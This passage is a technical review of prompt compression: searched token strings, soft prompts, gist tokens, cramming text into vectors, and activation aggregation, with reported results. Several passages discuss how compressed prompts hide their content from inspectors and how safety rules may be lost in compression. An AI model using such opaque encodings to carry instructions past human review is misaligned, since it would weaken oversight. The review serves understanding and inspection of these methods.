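One explanation for these results is that models infer the most likely sentence from the meaningful words, much as a person might with "aerate soil two ways". The other is that the tokens shift the model's probabilities through statistical associations that human readers don't use. If the first explanation is right, removing a string's keywords should make it fail, but reordering its tokens or removing the apparently meaningless ones should not. Under the second, the apparently meaningless tokens should matter too.

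When Duan and colleagues banned the original words and started the search without them, the strings worked much worse, although the paper gives no figures. This is good evidence that keywords matter.

It is less clear whether keywords are enough. The found strings did much better than shuffled words, but that could be because their words were in a better order. For "EcoGardens launched a new sustainable packaging initiative", the found string contains "EcoGardens", "launched" and "initiative" in the right order, with noise between them. In another comparison, Duan and colleagues kept the 70% of tokens with the most influence on the model, and accuracy on the maths problems was at most 25%. But in their starfish example, this deleted the number 14, which made the problem impossible to solve. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the noise in the found strings carries information.

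They also report that a model's internal representations of the found string and the original become more alike when the question is added after each. That might happen anyway, because both inputs then end in the same words.

Tests of word order give mixed results. Melamed and colleagues shuffled both twins and originals. With Pythia and Microsoft's small model Phi-2, shuffling changed the original's effect more than the twin's in at least 97% of pairs, as the keyword explanation predicts. With Mistral 7B, this happened in only 25% of pairs, and with Vicuna there was no clear difference.

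Replacing tokens is the best way to tell the two explanations apart. When Melamed and colleagues replaced single tokens with a marker for an unknown word, the effect of twins generally changed more than the effect of ordinary prompts. So the twins aren't just a few keywords surrounded by tokens that the model ignores.

Rakotonirina and colleagues ran a more detailed version with Pythia 6.9B and 208 strings. They first deleted every token they could without changing the output, which removed about 20% of them. They then tried 10,000 common tokens in place of each one that remained, and found three kinds:

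- Keywords had few working substitutes, and these were often related in meaning, such as "Irish" for "Ireland".
- Fillers had many substitutes, often with unrelated meanings, but the model's output changed if they were deleted.
- The last token could almost never be replaced. It usually formed a natural word pair with the start of the output.

Keywords fit the first explanation and fillers fit the second, since no human reader needs a word that almost any other word could replace. The last token fits both, because people also expect certain words to follow others.

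Older models also show evidence of purely statistical effects. *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (2021) finds that the better prompts for retrieving facts mostly matched the overall distribution of answers in the test rather than the meaning of the question. For instance, if many of the people in a test were born in London, a prompt that makes "London" more likely will raise the score without helping the model understand anything. Some of RLPrompt's gains could have a similar cause, such as correcting a bias towards "great", but Deng and colleagues didn't test this.

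Both explanations are probably right, but for different content. A search can replace a familiar task, such as making a review positive, with tokens that don't mention it, because the model learned to do the task in training. It can't do this with a fact about an invented company, such as a name or a number. The model has no other source for that fact, so the string has to contain it in some form, and someone inspecting the string might find it.

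## Soft prompts that replace a single instruction

The vectors in a soft prompt can take any values, while a search over tokens can only choose from the model's vocabulary. This also makes the vectors easier to optimise, because a program can shift a vector slightly in any direction and check whether the output improves, but can't make such a small change to a token like "soil".

To train a soft prompt, a developer first freezes the model, so that none of its own parameters can change. The developer then places a few vectors, often filled with random numbers, in front of the embeddings of an ordinary input. A program runs the model and computes a loss $\mathcal{L}$, which measures how far the output is from the desired one. For every number in the vectors, it works out whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves the number in the direction that lowers it:

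$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the numbers in the soft prompt, $\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}$ for the slope of the loss with respect to each of them, and $\eta$ for the step size. The program repeats this update thousands of times. Developers also use this procedure, called gradient descent, to train the model itself.

Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant introduced this method in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (2021) and called it prompt tuning. They trained each soft prompt on labelled examples of a task, with no text prompt to imitate. On their largest model, which had 11 billion parameters, prompt tuning worked as well as retraining the whole model. A soft prompt of five vectors for that model has only 20,480 numbers.

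### Training vectors to imitate a text prompt

Wingate, Shoeybi and Sorensen (2022), in *Prompt Compression and Contrastive Conditioning for Controllability and Toxicity Reduction*, used the same procedure for compression. They took a text prompt $x$ and trained $n$ vectors, written $\theta_n$, to have the same effect on the model:

$$\min_{\theta_n} \; \mathbb{E}_y \Big[ \mathrm{KL}\big(P(y \mid x) \,\|\, P(y \mid \theta_n)\big) \Big]$$

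$\mathbb{E}_y$ is an average over many continuations $y$, which are passages drawn at random from the Pile, a large collection of text. For each passage, the program compares the model's predictions when the passage follows the text prompt with its predictions when the passage follows the vectors. It then adjusts the vectors to bring the two sets of predictions closer together.

Wingate and colleagues compressed prompts with a median length of 274 words into soft prompts of 1 to 64 vectors, using four GPT-2 models with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The divergence fell steadily as the number of vectors grew, and for a given number of vectors it was similar in all four models.

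### What survives heavy compression

Wingate and colleagues tested what information the vectors kept by compressing a 98-word paragraph about Frank and Cindy, two bakers in Paris who love to travel. They asked the largest GPT-2 model questions about the couple and sampled 1,000 answers to each. Accuracy fell almost every time they reduced the number of vectors. It fell less for general questions, such as what the couple love to do, than for specific ones, such as which continent the couple haven't visited.

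They also followed the soft prompt with "Now repeat the text:" and measured the probability the model assigned to each token of the paragraph. With 64 vectors, the model still favoured "Frank and Cindy", "bakers" and "city of Paris, France". With one vector, most of the content was gone, but "Frank", "of" and "France" remained more probable than with no prompt. Information from the beginning of the paragraph survived better than that from the end.

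The paragraph is only about 120 tokens long, so 64 vectors compress it less than 2x, and even at that ratio some details were starting to be lost. The evidence is thin, though, because it comes from one paragraph and twelve questions, and two of the printed answers don't match the text.

The training method probably explains part of the loss. In a random passage from the Pile, the next token rarely depends on whether Frank and Cindy have been to Africa. A general leaning towards France or travel affects many more predictions, so training favours it. A rule such as "do not refund more than $1500" also matters only in rare situations, so it might fade too. Wingate and colleagues didn't test rules, and GPT-2 is too old and small to follow them reliably.

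### Controlling style with contrasting prompts

General tone is enough for some purposes. Wingate and colleagues used compressed prompts to make GPT-2 less toxic, with one prompt full of kind sentences and another full of racist, sexist and vulgar ones. For each new token, they ran the model three times: on the text so far, on the text with the kind prompt in front, and on the text with the toxic prompt in front. If these runs give a candidate token $t$ the probabilities $P(t)$, $P^+(t)$ and $P^-(t)$, its new probability is proportional to

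$$P(t) \left( \frac{P^+(t)}{P^+(t) + P^-(t)} \right)^{\omega}$$

where $\omega$ sets the strength of the effect. Suppose an insult has a probability of 0.01 after the kind prompt and 0.04 after the toxic one. The fraction is then 0.2, compared with 0.5 for a neutral word that is equally probable after both. With $\omega = 1$, the insult becomes 0.4 times as likely relative to the neutral word as it was before. With $\omega = 10$, the factor is $0.4^{10}$, or about one ten-thousandth.

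The toxic prompt had about 900 tokens and filled most of GPT-2's 1,024-token input window. Wingate and colleagues compressed both prompts, then generated 25 continuations for each of 2,000 sentence openings and scored their toxicity automatically. Nearly all the compressed prompts reduced toxicity at least as much as the full text, and a single vector often worked best. The researchers suggest that the smallest soft prompts keep only the essential attribute, here toxicity.

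This is a compression ratio of 900x, but only for a task that needs a contrast in tone. The task did not require the vector to preserve any particular sentence, and the Frank and Cindy test suggests that it preserved very little of the sentences.

Soft prompts also combined less well than text. Wingate and colleagues gave GPT-2 the opening "I thought the movie was" after a prompt about cats, a prompt with negative sentiment, or both. With the cat prompt alone, 60% of continuations mentioned cats when the prompt was text and 69% when it was 32 vectors. Adding the negative prompt lowered these figures to 50% for text and 23% for vectors. Wingate and colleagues call compressed prompts "largely compositional", which seems too strong for the cat result.

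### Training costs and dependence on one model

Wingate and colleagues trained each prompt for one to four hours on a single high-end graphics processor, even though their largest model was tiny by current standards. That much training makes sense only for a prompt that an application uses many times. With gist tokens, developers train a model once to compress any instruction, so they don't need to train again for each prompt.

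Training a soft prompt also requires access to the model's internals, because the program has to trace the loss back through every layer to the input. A customer whose provider accepts only text can't train a soft prompt or use one that has already been trained.

Soft prompts depend on a single model because each model develops its own embeddings during training. The 500th number in a vector has no shared meaning across models, and the vectors may differ in length. *Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?* (2023) moved soft prompts between models whose embeddings all had 768 numbers and found that they "generalize extremely poorly". The exception was transfer between a large model and a smaller one trained to imitate it, probably because the smaller model's embeddings started as copies of the larger one's. Replacing each vector with the nearest real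 token also failed, cutting accuracy on one fact-retrieval test from 48.26% to 1.21%.

Soft prompts can sometimes be converted from one model to another. In *On Transferability of Prompt Tuning for Natural Language Processing*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2021) projected soft prompts from one model's embedding space into another's. *Zero-Shot Continuous Prompt Transfer* (2023) describes a way to transfer them without training on the new model's task, by representing the vectors in relative terms.

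Soft prompts can also partly transfer between versions of the same model. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) tested this with models that process both images and text. On 18 of 20 datasets, the raw vectors worked better on another version than the original model's written description of them did, but most of their value still depended on the original model. Inspecting a soft prompt with even a closely related model may therefore give a misleading impression of what it does.

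### How much one vector can hold

A vector takes up far more bits than a token. For example, a vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers takes up 65,536 bits, while a token from a vocabulary of 32,000 takes up about 15 bits.

The model can't use most of those bits, however. Changing the last bit of one number usually leaves the output the same, so that bit carries no usable information. Different vectors can also have the same effect, which reduces the useful capacity further. That capacity depends on how finely the model responds to its input, and researchers have to measure it.

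Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) did this in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* by training a vector to make a frozen model reproduce one text. Their texts were excerpts from old books, random words, and fan fiction published after October 2024, which the models couldn't have seen in training. The table gives the longest texts that models reproduced from a single vector with at least 99% of the tokens correct.

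| Model | Numbers in the vector | Books | Fan fiction | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 80 tokens | 80 | 65 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 160 | 192 | 139 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,048 | 512 | 512 | 316 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 1,568 | 1,568 | 792 |

The books and the fan fiction gave almost the same results, so the models weren't simply remembering the books. Llama-3.2-1B stored about three times as much as Pythia-1.4B in a vector of the same size, so capacity depends on the model as well as the vector.

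Kuratov and colleagues found that the limit is the amount of surprise in a text rather than its length. They measured how much the vector reduced the number of bits the model needs to predict the text:

$$C = H_{\text{without vector}} - H_{\text{with vector}}$$

For Llama-3.1-8B, $C$ averaged about 4,900 bits on the books and 4,500 on random words. The model can already predict much of an ordinary book, so each token needs only about 3 bits from the vector, and 1,568 tokens fit. Random words need nearly twice as much per token, so about half as many fit. If a text needs more bits than the vector can supply, the vector still removes roughly the same number of bits of uncertainty, and the rest remains.

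By this measure, the model uses about 7% of the vector's 65,536 bits. The vector also takes more disk space than the text it reproduces. Capacity grew almost in proportion to the number of vectors, and Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 7,168 tokens from 16 of them. Kuratov and colleagues estimate that 128 vectors could hold all of *The Hobbit*, but they didn't test this.

The method takes up to 20 minutes per text for the larger models, and it was not tested on models above 8 billion parameters. Training from different random starting points produced very different vectors for the same text, and the model made errors when given vectors on the line between two working ones. An inspector therefore can't identify a crammed text by comparing its vector with a catalogue of known ones. But an inspector with the right model may be able to recover the text by letting the model generate from the vector.

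### Whether the model can recite the text unaided

Kuratov and colleagues measured the 99% accuracy using teacher forcing. When they tested each token, they gave the model the correct tokens before it, even if the model had got some of them wrong. This stops one error from causing others, as it could when a model generates text on its own and has to build on its mistakes.

Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Cramming*, repeated the experiment without this help. The errors turned out to be concentrated in the first two tokens, where they do the most damage. Across three sets of runs with Llama-3.1-8B and 1,568 tokens, small differences in accuracy with teacher forcing led to very different results when the model generated the text alone:

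| Accuracy with teacher forcing | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|
| 99.07% | 0.4% |
| 99.72% | 1.3% |
| 99.96% | 40.4% |

Their own method starts with the first token of a text and adds one token at a time. After each addition, it trains the vector until the model gets every token right, and it stops when it can't add another within a fixed number of training steps. With Llama-3.1-8B, the method reached an average of 1,438 tokens.

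According to the main text of the paper, generation at that length is perfect, but an appendix reports only 68.5%. Training stops once the correct token scores slightly higher than the next best, so tiny rounding differences during generation can reverse their order. When Tarasov and colleagues required a clear lead and gave extra weight to tokens that lacked it, Llama-3.1-8B reproduced every text perfectly, but the average length fell to 700 tokens. They prefer to make the calculations during generation match those in training, which in principle would avoid this loss of capacity.

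They also tested how capacity depends on the model by removing layers from Qwen3-8B and briefly retraining the rest. On average, a vector held 119 tokens with one layer, 625 with eight, and 774 with all 36. The vector stayed the same size, so the extra capacity came from the layers that unpack it.

### Whether the model can use the text

A model might recite a text perfectly and still be unable to answer questions about it. Tarasov and colleagues tested this by placing a crammed vector in front of the text it encoded, so the model still had all the original words. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending for a passage, adding the vector lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 61.9% to 40.8%, where guessing would give 25%.

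The damage was greater when the model had to write its answer. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, replacing the worked examples and the question with a crammed vector reduced accuracy to almost zero, and the model produced no valid answers. A random vector did little harm, so the training caused the problem rather than the unfamiliar input itself.

Tarasov and colleagues then blocked the model's attention to the vector in selected layers. Blocking the first several layers restored normal accuracy on HellaSwag but left the model unable to recite the text. They conclude that the vector pushes the model into reciting instead of giving it information it can use flexibly. *Rethinking Soft Compression in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports a similar conflict between full reconstruction and useful answers when a trained encoder produces the vectors.

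This helps explain why one vector could hold 1,568 tokens in one experiment and almost nothing about Frank and Cindy in another. Pythia-1.4B, close in size to the largest GPT-2, reproduced a 160-token text from one vector, and that text is longer than the whole paragraph about the couple. A lack of space is therefore probably not the main reason the details disappeared. Wingate and colleagues trained their vectors to influence any text that might follow, while Kuratov and colleagues trained theirs to produce one fixed text. Tarasov and colleagues describe making a single vector do both as the central open problem.

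## Gist tokens that compress any instruction in one pass

A developer has to train a new soft prompt for every instruction. *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens* (Mu, Li and Goodman, 2023) introduces gisting, which trains a model once to compress instructions in general. The trained model then compresses a new instruction in one forward pass into the stored activations of one or more gist tokens.

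### How the mask makes the model compress

Gisting is a variation on instruction tuning, which trains a model to produce a good answer from an instruction and an input. For example, given the instruction "Translate French:" and the input "The cat", the model learns to produce "Le chat".

Mu and colleagues added a new token, the gist token, to the vocabulary and put one or more copies of it between the instruction and the input. They also changed the attention mask, which controls what each token can attend to. Normally a token can attend to itself and everything before it. Under the new mask, tokens after the gist tokens can't attend to the instruction. In the table, each row shows what one token can attend to, and G1 and G2 are two copies of the gist token.

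| Token | Translate | French: | G1 | G2 | The | cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translate | yes | | | | | |
| French: | yes | yes | | | | |
| G1 | yes | yes | yes | | | |
| G2 | yes | yes | yes | yes | | |
| The | blocked | blocked | yes | yes | yes | |
| cat | blocked | blocked | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The empty cells mark later tokens, which this kind of model can never attend to. The four blocked cells are the only change, and the same block applies to every token of the answer.

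As a result, the instruction can influence the answer only through G1 and G2. If their activations contain nothing about translating into French, the model has no information about what to do with "The cat", and training penalises its wrong answers. Gradient descent adjusts the model until the gist tokens encode the task from the instruction and the later tokens use it. Nobody specifies what the activations should contain, and there is no separate reward for compressing well. The new mask takes about ten lines of code and adds no compute to instruction tuning.

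Some models have an encoder, in which tokens can also attend to later ones. For these, Mu and colleagues also stopped the instruction and the gist tokens from attending to the input. Otherwise the gist activations would partly depend on that input, and a developer couldn't reuse them with others.

To use the trained model, a developer runs it on an instruction followed by the gist tokens, saves the gist tokens' keys and values, and discards everything else.

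### The same token for every message

The gist token always has the same embedding, so the instruction's content is entirely in the activations. An inspector who sees only the tokens would find the same gist token after an instruction to translate and after an instruction to delete files.

The instruction affects a gist token's keys and values only from the second layer onwards. Each layer computes a token's keys and values before attention brings in information from other tokens, so the gist token's first-layer keys and values depend only on its embedding and position.

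LLaMA-7B, one of the two models Mu and colleagues used, has 32 layers, and each layer stores a key and a value of 4,096 numbers each for every token. One gist token therefore holds 262,144 numbers, 64 times as many as a soft-prompt vector for the same model. At four bytes per number, this takes 1.05 megabytes, far more than the text of a short instruction, so gisting saves memory only compared with storing the full instruction's activations.

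### Context distillation, for one instruction and for many

Mu and colleagues describe gisting as an extension of context distillation, in which a developer trains a model to behave without a prompt as it used to behave with one. Write $t$ for the instruction, $x$ for the input and $y$ for the answer. If $P$ is the original model and $P_t$ the new one, the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CD}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P(y \mid t, x)\,\|\,P_t(y \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

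where $\mathbb{E}_x$ is an average over inputs. The developer doesn't have to collect any data, because the original model can write both the inputs and the answers. The soft prompts of Wingate and colleagues follow the same idea, with a few trained vectors in place of a retrained model.

Gisting also averages over instructions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{G} = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,x}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P(y \mid t, x)\,\|\,P_G(y \mid G(t), x)\big)\Big]$$

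$G(t)$ stands for the gist activations the model computes from $t$, and $P_G$ is the model that uses them. One set of weights has to work for many instructions, which encourages the model to learn a general way of compressing them that it can also apply to instructions that weren't in the training data.

Instead of computing these divergences, Mu and colleagues trained their models to predict the next token in answers written by versions of GPT-3, so the models learned to imitate GPT-3. Training LLaMA-7B took about seven hours on four high-end graphics processors, or about 28 processor-hours. Wingate and colleagues needed one to four hours per soft prompt, so they could have trained 7 to 28 prompts with the same processor time, although they used much smaller models.

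### Results on short instructions

The training data came from two public collections and contained 130,321 examples with 104,664 different instructions. About 59% of the instructions had no separate input, as in "Write me a poem about frogs". Mu and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B and FLAN-T5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter model with an encoder, both now long out of date. A single gist token worked about as well as two, five or ten, so the main results use one.

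They compared each gist model with three controls:

- One model had the same training but could still attend to the instruction. This shows how well the model does without compression.
- Another never saw the instruction.
- A third saw only part or all of one keyword. For example, "Write a letter to your boss asking for an increase in salary" became "salary".

ChatGPT judged whether the model under test or the uncompressed control gave the better answer. A win rate of 50% means the two were equally good. The table gives the win rates for LLaMA-7B.

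| Instructions | One gist token | One keyword | No instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in training, with new inputs | 48.6% | 34.5% | 31.5% |
| Not seen in training | 49.7% | 29.3% | 25.4% |
| Written by people | 45.8% | 24.6% | 22.2% |

The model without instructions won fairly often, partly because an input can reveal the task. One input listed a person's name and the main points for a Twitter bio, and the model wrote a bio without being told to. The keyword did little better than no instruction, so the gist token contained much more than the topic.

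FLAN-T5-XXL did slightly worse, with win rates of 50.8%, 46.2% and 42.5% on the three sets. Mu and colleagues also asked people to judge 100 of the human-written cases. The judges preferred the gist model's answers 52.3% of the time for LLaMA-7B (95% confidence interval 46.1% to 58.4%) and 40.6% of the time for FLAN-T5-XXL (34.6% to 46.8%). Compression therefore made FLAN-T5-XXL worse, while the judges found no clear difference for LLaMA-7B.

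The paper's headline figure of 26x compression comes from the human-written instructions, which averaged 26 tokens and each became one gist token. Twenty-six tokens is a sentence or two, so the figure doesn't show that gisting can compress a page of text.

Models that behave differently can also give equally good answers. The gist models' answers matched the control's word for word nearly half the time on instructions seen in training, 20% to 25% on unseen ones, and about 10% on human-written ones. The gist models and the control were trained separately, so some of their answers would have differed anyway. But we can't tell from a win rate whether a model is following a slightly different instruction and doing it well.

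### Lost details and endless lists

Mu and colleagues describe two kinds of failure. In the first, the model loses exact wording. When asked to choose a news category from a list that included "Arts & Culture", FLAN-T5-XXL's gist model answered "Culture". In the second, the model doesn't stop. When asked how to generate a table of contents in LaTeX, a typesetting system, LLaMA-7B's gist model began correctly and then repeated "The Basics" for hundreds of tokens. The control didn't do this, and Mu and colleagues don't know why the gist model did.

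Similar problems appear in the first ten human-written cases, which are printed in the paper's appendix. LLaMA-7B's gist model repeated the same tasks several times in a to-do list for a pharmacy. When asked for the top cities in France, FLAN-T5-XXL's gist model described only Paris, while the control named six cities. Sometimes the gist model did better. LLaMA-7B's gist model completed Einstein's supposed remark that two things are infinite, the universe and human stupidity, while its control gave "the number of integers and the number of witticisms".

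Writing "Culture" for "Arts & Culture" is a harmless mistake, but the same kind of loss could turn "refund at most $1500" into permission to give refunds. Mu and colleagues didn't test instructions that set limits or prohibitions. They warn that compression loses some of an instruction's nuance and urge developers to check that the loss is safe before deploying a gist model.

### Why the time savings were small

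For both models, gisting took 40% fewer operations than processing the full instruction every time, but it cut the running time by only 6.8% for LLaMA-7B and 4.2% for FLAN-T5-XXL. With short inputs, much of the time is spent moving the model's weights from memory to the processor, and gisting doesn't change that.

Storing the uncompressed instruction for reuse gave LLaMA-7B most of the speedup. It reduced the time per step from 23.4 to 22.1 milliseconds, and gisting reduced it to 21.8, a further 1%. Both methods needed almost the same number of operations. FLAN-T5-XXL can't normally reuse a stored instruction, because its encoder processes the instruction and the input together.

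The stronger argument for gisting is that it saves memory. A provider that stores prompts for many customers could fit 26 times as many into the same space. Gisting would save more time with longer prompts, but even 2,000 stored tokens add only about 10% to the operations LLaMA-7B needs for each new token.

### AutoCompressors, ICAE and 500xCompressor

Later systems compressed documents as well as instructions. AutoCompressors (2023) process a long text segment by segment and pass summary vectors from one segment to the next, as the survey *From Long Context to Selective Memory* (2026) describes. The model reads these vectors at its input, as a soft prompt. The in-context autoencoder, or ICAE (2023), places a few learned tokens at the end of the text. An encoder with its own trained weights turns these tokens into vectors, and a decoder works from the vectors instead of the text. *Sentence-Anchored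 Gist Compression for Long-Context LLMs* (2025) reports that ICAE reaches up to 4x compression. 500xCompressor (2024) has a similar design but gives the decoder the learned tokens' keys and values from every layer, as gisting does.

### Why gisting fails on longer texts

In *Long Context In-Context Compression by Getting to the Gist of Gisting*, Petrov, Sandler and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer questions about compressed texts. They confirmed that gisting works on short instructions at up to 10x compression, but it failed on longer texts. The table gives the percentage of answers from the reader model, Google's Gemma 2 9B, that another model judged wrong.

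| What the model had | English exams, about 350 tokens | Wikipedia paragraphs, about 305 tokens | Fairy tales, about 3,475 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 4.4 | 12.2 | 18.2 |
| Gisting, 2x | 33.5 | 60.6 | 70.6 |
| Averaging, 2x | 12.6 | 29.6 | 36.8 |
| GistPool, 2x | 10.8 | 16.6 | 40.2 |
| Gisting, 10x | 29.0 | 57.2 | 72.8 |
| Averaging, 10x | 18.0 | 41.6 | 57.6 |
| GistPool, 10x | 8.2 | 22.4 | 38.2 |
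| No text | 24.8 | 65.6 | 71.8 |

On the exams and the fairy tales, the gist model did about as badly as a model given no text, or worse. Averaging, a far simpler method, did much better. It replaces the activations of each group of two or ten neighbouring tokens with their average, and the model only has to learn to read the result.

A smaller version of Gemma 2 had trouble even at 1x, where there are as many gist tokens as text tokens and the model could simply copy the text. Petrov and colleagues identify three causes:

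- The gist token delays information. Later tokens normally receive the output of one layer in the next layer. With gisting, the gist token has to pick it up first, so it arrives a layer late.
- One set of weights has to do two jobs, compressing the text and answering questions about it.
- Attention has difficulty picking out a small part of a long text. To copy the 200th token, a gist token must give it a much higher score than the 199th and 201st. The longer the text, the harder it is to keep such close positions apart.

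They support the third point with a proof that, under certain assumptions, attention can't copy from arbitrarily long texts. The proof doesn't show that 350 tokens is too long. In a separate, more relevant experiment, a single layer was trained to average groups of tokens in sequences of up to 512 tokens, and it failed when sequence length varied.

Their own method, GistPool, addresses all three causes. It moves the gist activations down one layer, uses separate weights for compression, and spreads the gist tokens through the text so that each attends only to a nearby stretch. Moving the activations alone helped very little. GistPool made clearly fewer errors than gisting on all three kinds of text.

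The comparison may be somewhat unfair to gisting. Petrov and colleagues found that the compression weights needed a learning rate ten times higher than the other weights. They used the higher rate for GistPool but not for the original method, so some of gisting's errors may come from too little training.

### Three ways that gists lose information

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Silver Bullet or a Compromise for Full Attention?*, also found that the position of the gist tokens matters. They trained three versions of Llama 3.1 8B to compress long texts in segments of about 2,000 tokens. The first passed summary vectors from one segment to the next, as AutoCompressors do. The second put gist tokens at the end of each segment and kept their keys and values. The third spread the gist tokens evenly among the text tokens.

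| Task | No compression | Summary vectors, 4x | Gists at the end, 4x | Gists spread out, 4x | Gists spread out, 32x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about retrieved documents | 61.8 | 49.9 | 51.7 | 60.6 | 53.1 |
| Learning from many examples | 62.3 | 29.4 | 36.0 | 70.6 | 36.4 |
| Ranking documents by relevance | 39.9 | 2.1 | 5.2 | 23.4 | 3.1 |
| Exact recall | 93.9 | 11.2 | 14.2 | 40.6 | 11.9 |

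At 4x compression, the third version almost matched the uncompressed model on questions about documents, but it lost more than half the score on exact recall. A developer who tested only with document questions could easily conclude that compression had lost nothing.

Deng and colleagues named three patterns in the failures. In the first, "lost by the boundary", predictions were worst just after a segment boundary, where the model has only gists to attend to. Later in the segment, it can also attend to the uncompressed tokens before the current one. When the answer to a GSM8K maths problem began at a boundary, the model got about 32% right, compared with 51% to 52% in the main tests.

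The second pattern is "lost if surprise". Deng and colleagues hid a sentence in documents mostly about one subject. The sentence gave the "special food" of either that subject or an unrelated "Mr. Tree". At 4x compression, the model recalled both about 90% of the time. At 8x, it recalled the related sentence 50.7% of the time and the one about Mr. Tree 35.8%. When the sentence gave an eight-digit number instead of a food, the 8x figures were 69.2% and 59.0%.

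Gists seem to keep what fits the general theme, which is roughly the opposite of what token dropping by perplexity does. A single safety rule in a long document about something else might therefore be especially likely to get lost, though Deng and colleagues didn't test rules.

The third pattern, "lost along the way", appears when the model has to copy something long. The uncompressed model copied all 32 digits of a random identifier about as reliably as the first four. The compressed models were less than half as accurate on all 32 digits as on the first four. The identifier is spread over several gist tokens, and a model that starts correctly can lose its place when it moves from one to the next.

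### About three tokens per gist

Deng and colleagues measured what a single gist token retains by training decoders to rebuild the text it replaced. The stronger decoder was a full 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and the weaker one had a single layer.

| Compression ratio | Stronger decoder | Weaker decoder |
|---|---|---|
| 4x | 77.3% | 53.9% |
| 8x | 39.9% | 19.2% |
| 16x | 19.3% | 9.6% |
| 32x | 10.0% | 5.1% |

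The paper prints the third ratio as 10x, but its other experiments use 16x, and the results fit 16x better. Multiplying each percentage by the number of tokens replaced gives almost the same result every time. The stronger decoder recovered 3.1 of 4 tokens, 3.2 of 8, 3.1 of 16 and 3.2 of 32. A gist token that covered more text didn't retain more of the exact wording.

A lack of space can't explain such a low figure, because Kuratov and colleagues fitted 1,568 tokens into one vector for a model of the same size, and a gist token contains more numbers than that vector. They optimised each vector for one text, though, while a gist model has to compress any text in a single pass. The decoders also had only 2,000 training steps, so a better-trained decoder might recover more.

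Deng and colleagues improved gists by adding a second training objective, rebuilding the text from each gist token, and by giving extra weight to tokens that are hard to predict without the earlier segments. Together these changes raised exact recall from 40.6 to 62.1 at 4x compression, but only from 11.9 to 13.1 at 32x.

A later paper by the same group, *UniGist* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), made much more progress. It examined attention in a trained gist model and found that tokens attended little to earlier segments. Nearby uncompressed text is usually enough to predict the next word, so training does little to teach the model to use the gists. UniGist removes the segments during training. Each token can attend to all the earlier gists but only to roughly the last 128 uncompressed tokens, so the model has to rely on the gists much more often.

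At 4x, UniGist scored 91.3 on exact recall, compared with 99.3 for the uncompressed model and 23.2 for AutoCompressors. Its average across six kinds of task was 60.4, compared with 63.9 for the uncompressed model. The training method therefore probably caused much of the loss of detail at 4x in the 2024 study. The main tests didn't go beyond 4x, so they don't show whether this holds at higher ratios. *From Long Context to Selective Memory* still recommends combining gists and similar representations with other methods, such as retrieval that can be traced back to the source.

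### Gist tokens at the ends of sentences

Spacing gist tokens evenly can split a sentence or a number between two of them. Tarasov, Goncharova and Kuznetsov instead put the gist tokens after every full stop, question mark and exclamation mark. Each ordinary token can attend to its own sentence and to the gist tokens of all earlier sentences. They trained Llama 3.2 3B with one, two, four or eight gist tokens per sentence.

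| Gist tokens per sentence | Compression on the recall test | Recall | Questions about long texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compression | 1x | 100 | 37.3 |
| 8 | 2.2x | 98 | 33.5 |
| 4 | 4.4x | 96 | 33.4 |
| 2 | 8.9x | 46 | 34.5 |
| 1 | 17.8x | 3 | 33.9 |

Recall fell sharply between 4.4x and 17.8x compression, while scores on questions about long texts hardly changed. With only 100 cases per task, small differences don't mean much, but the drop in recall from 96 to 3 is far too large to be chance. The recall score at 8.9x doesn't fit well with Tarasov and colleagues' claim of 2x to 8x compression "without significant performance degradation".

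The method also depends on punctuation. One test used a list of questions, each followed by a numbered label such as "label: 4". Without a full stop after the label, the model treated the label as part of the next question and compressed the two together. Adding the full stop, a change a person would hardly notice, nearly doubled the score.

### Adding activations together

Most of these methods retrain the model that reads the compressed prompt. Ardoin, Einsele and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Compression via Activation Aggregation*, left the reader model unchanged and trained only a small separate network. The reader model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, first processes the instruction up to layer 12, which gives one activation vector $h_i$ for each of the $T$ tokens. The small network looks at each vector and gives it a weight $w_i$. The compressed prompt is the weighted sum:

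$$v = \sum_{i=1}^{T} w_i h_i$$

The reader model then starts again with a placeholder token and the user's input. At layer 2, a program replaces the placeholder's activation with $v$, and the model continues as usual. The vector has 4,096 numbers, far fewer than a gist token stores in LLaMA-7B.

Ardoin and colleagues trained the network on eight simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital or giving the opposite of a word. They tested it on new wordings of those tasks and on three new tasks: translating from French to English, giving the symbol of a chemical element, and adding small numbers.

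| What the model had | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Full instruction | 86.9% | 95.0% |
| Weighted sum | 85.4% | 63.0% |
| Vector from a small transformer | 70.6% | 43.9% |
| No instruction | 34.0% | 18.5% |

The paper's main result, a loss of less than 2%, applies only to the familiar tasks. For those, the vector needs to convey little more than which of eight tasks to do, which takes only three bits. On new tasks, the weighted sum recovered about 58% of the difference between no instruction and the full one. The small transformer, which could combine the activations in more complicated ways, did worse on both sets, probably because it fitted the training examples too closely.

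A harder test used multiple-choice science questions. The vector contained the question, and the model saw only the four possible answers. Accuracy was 77%, compared with about 25% for guessing. Every question was different, so the network couldn't succeed just by recognising a familiar task. Ardoin and colleagues didn't test long prompts or tasks that need several steps of reasoning.

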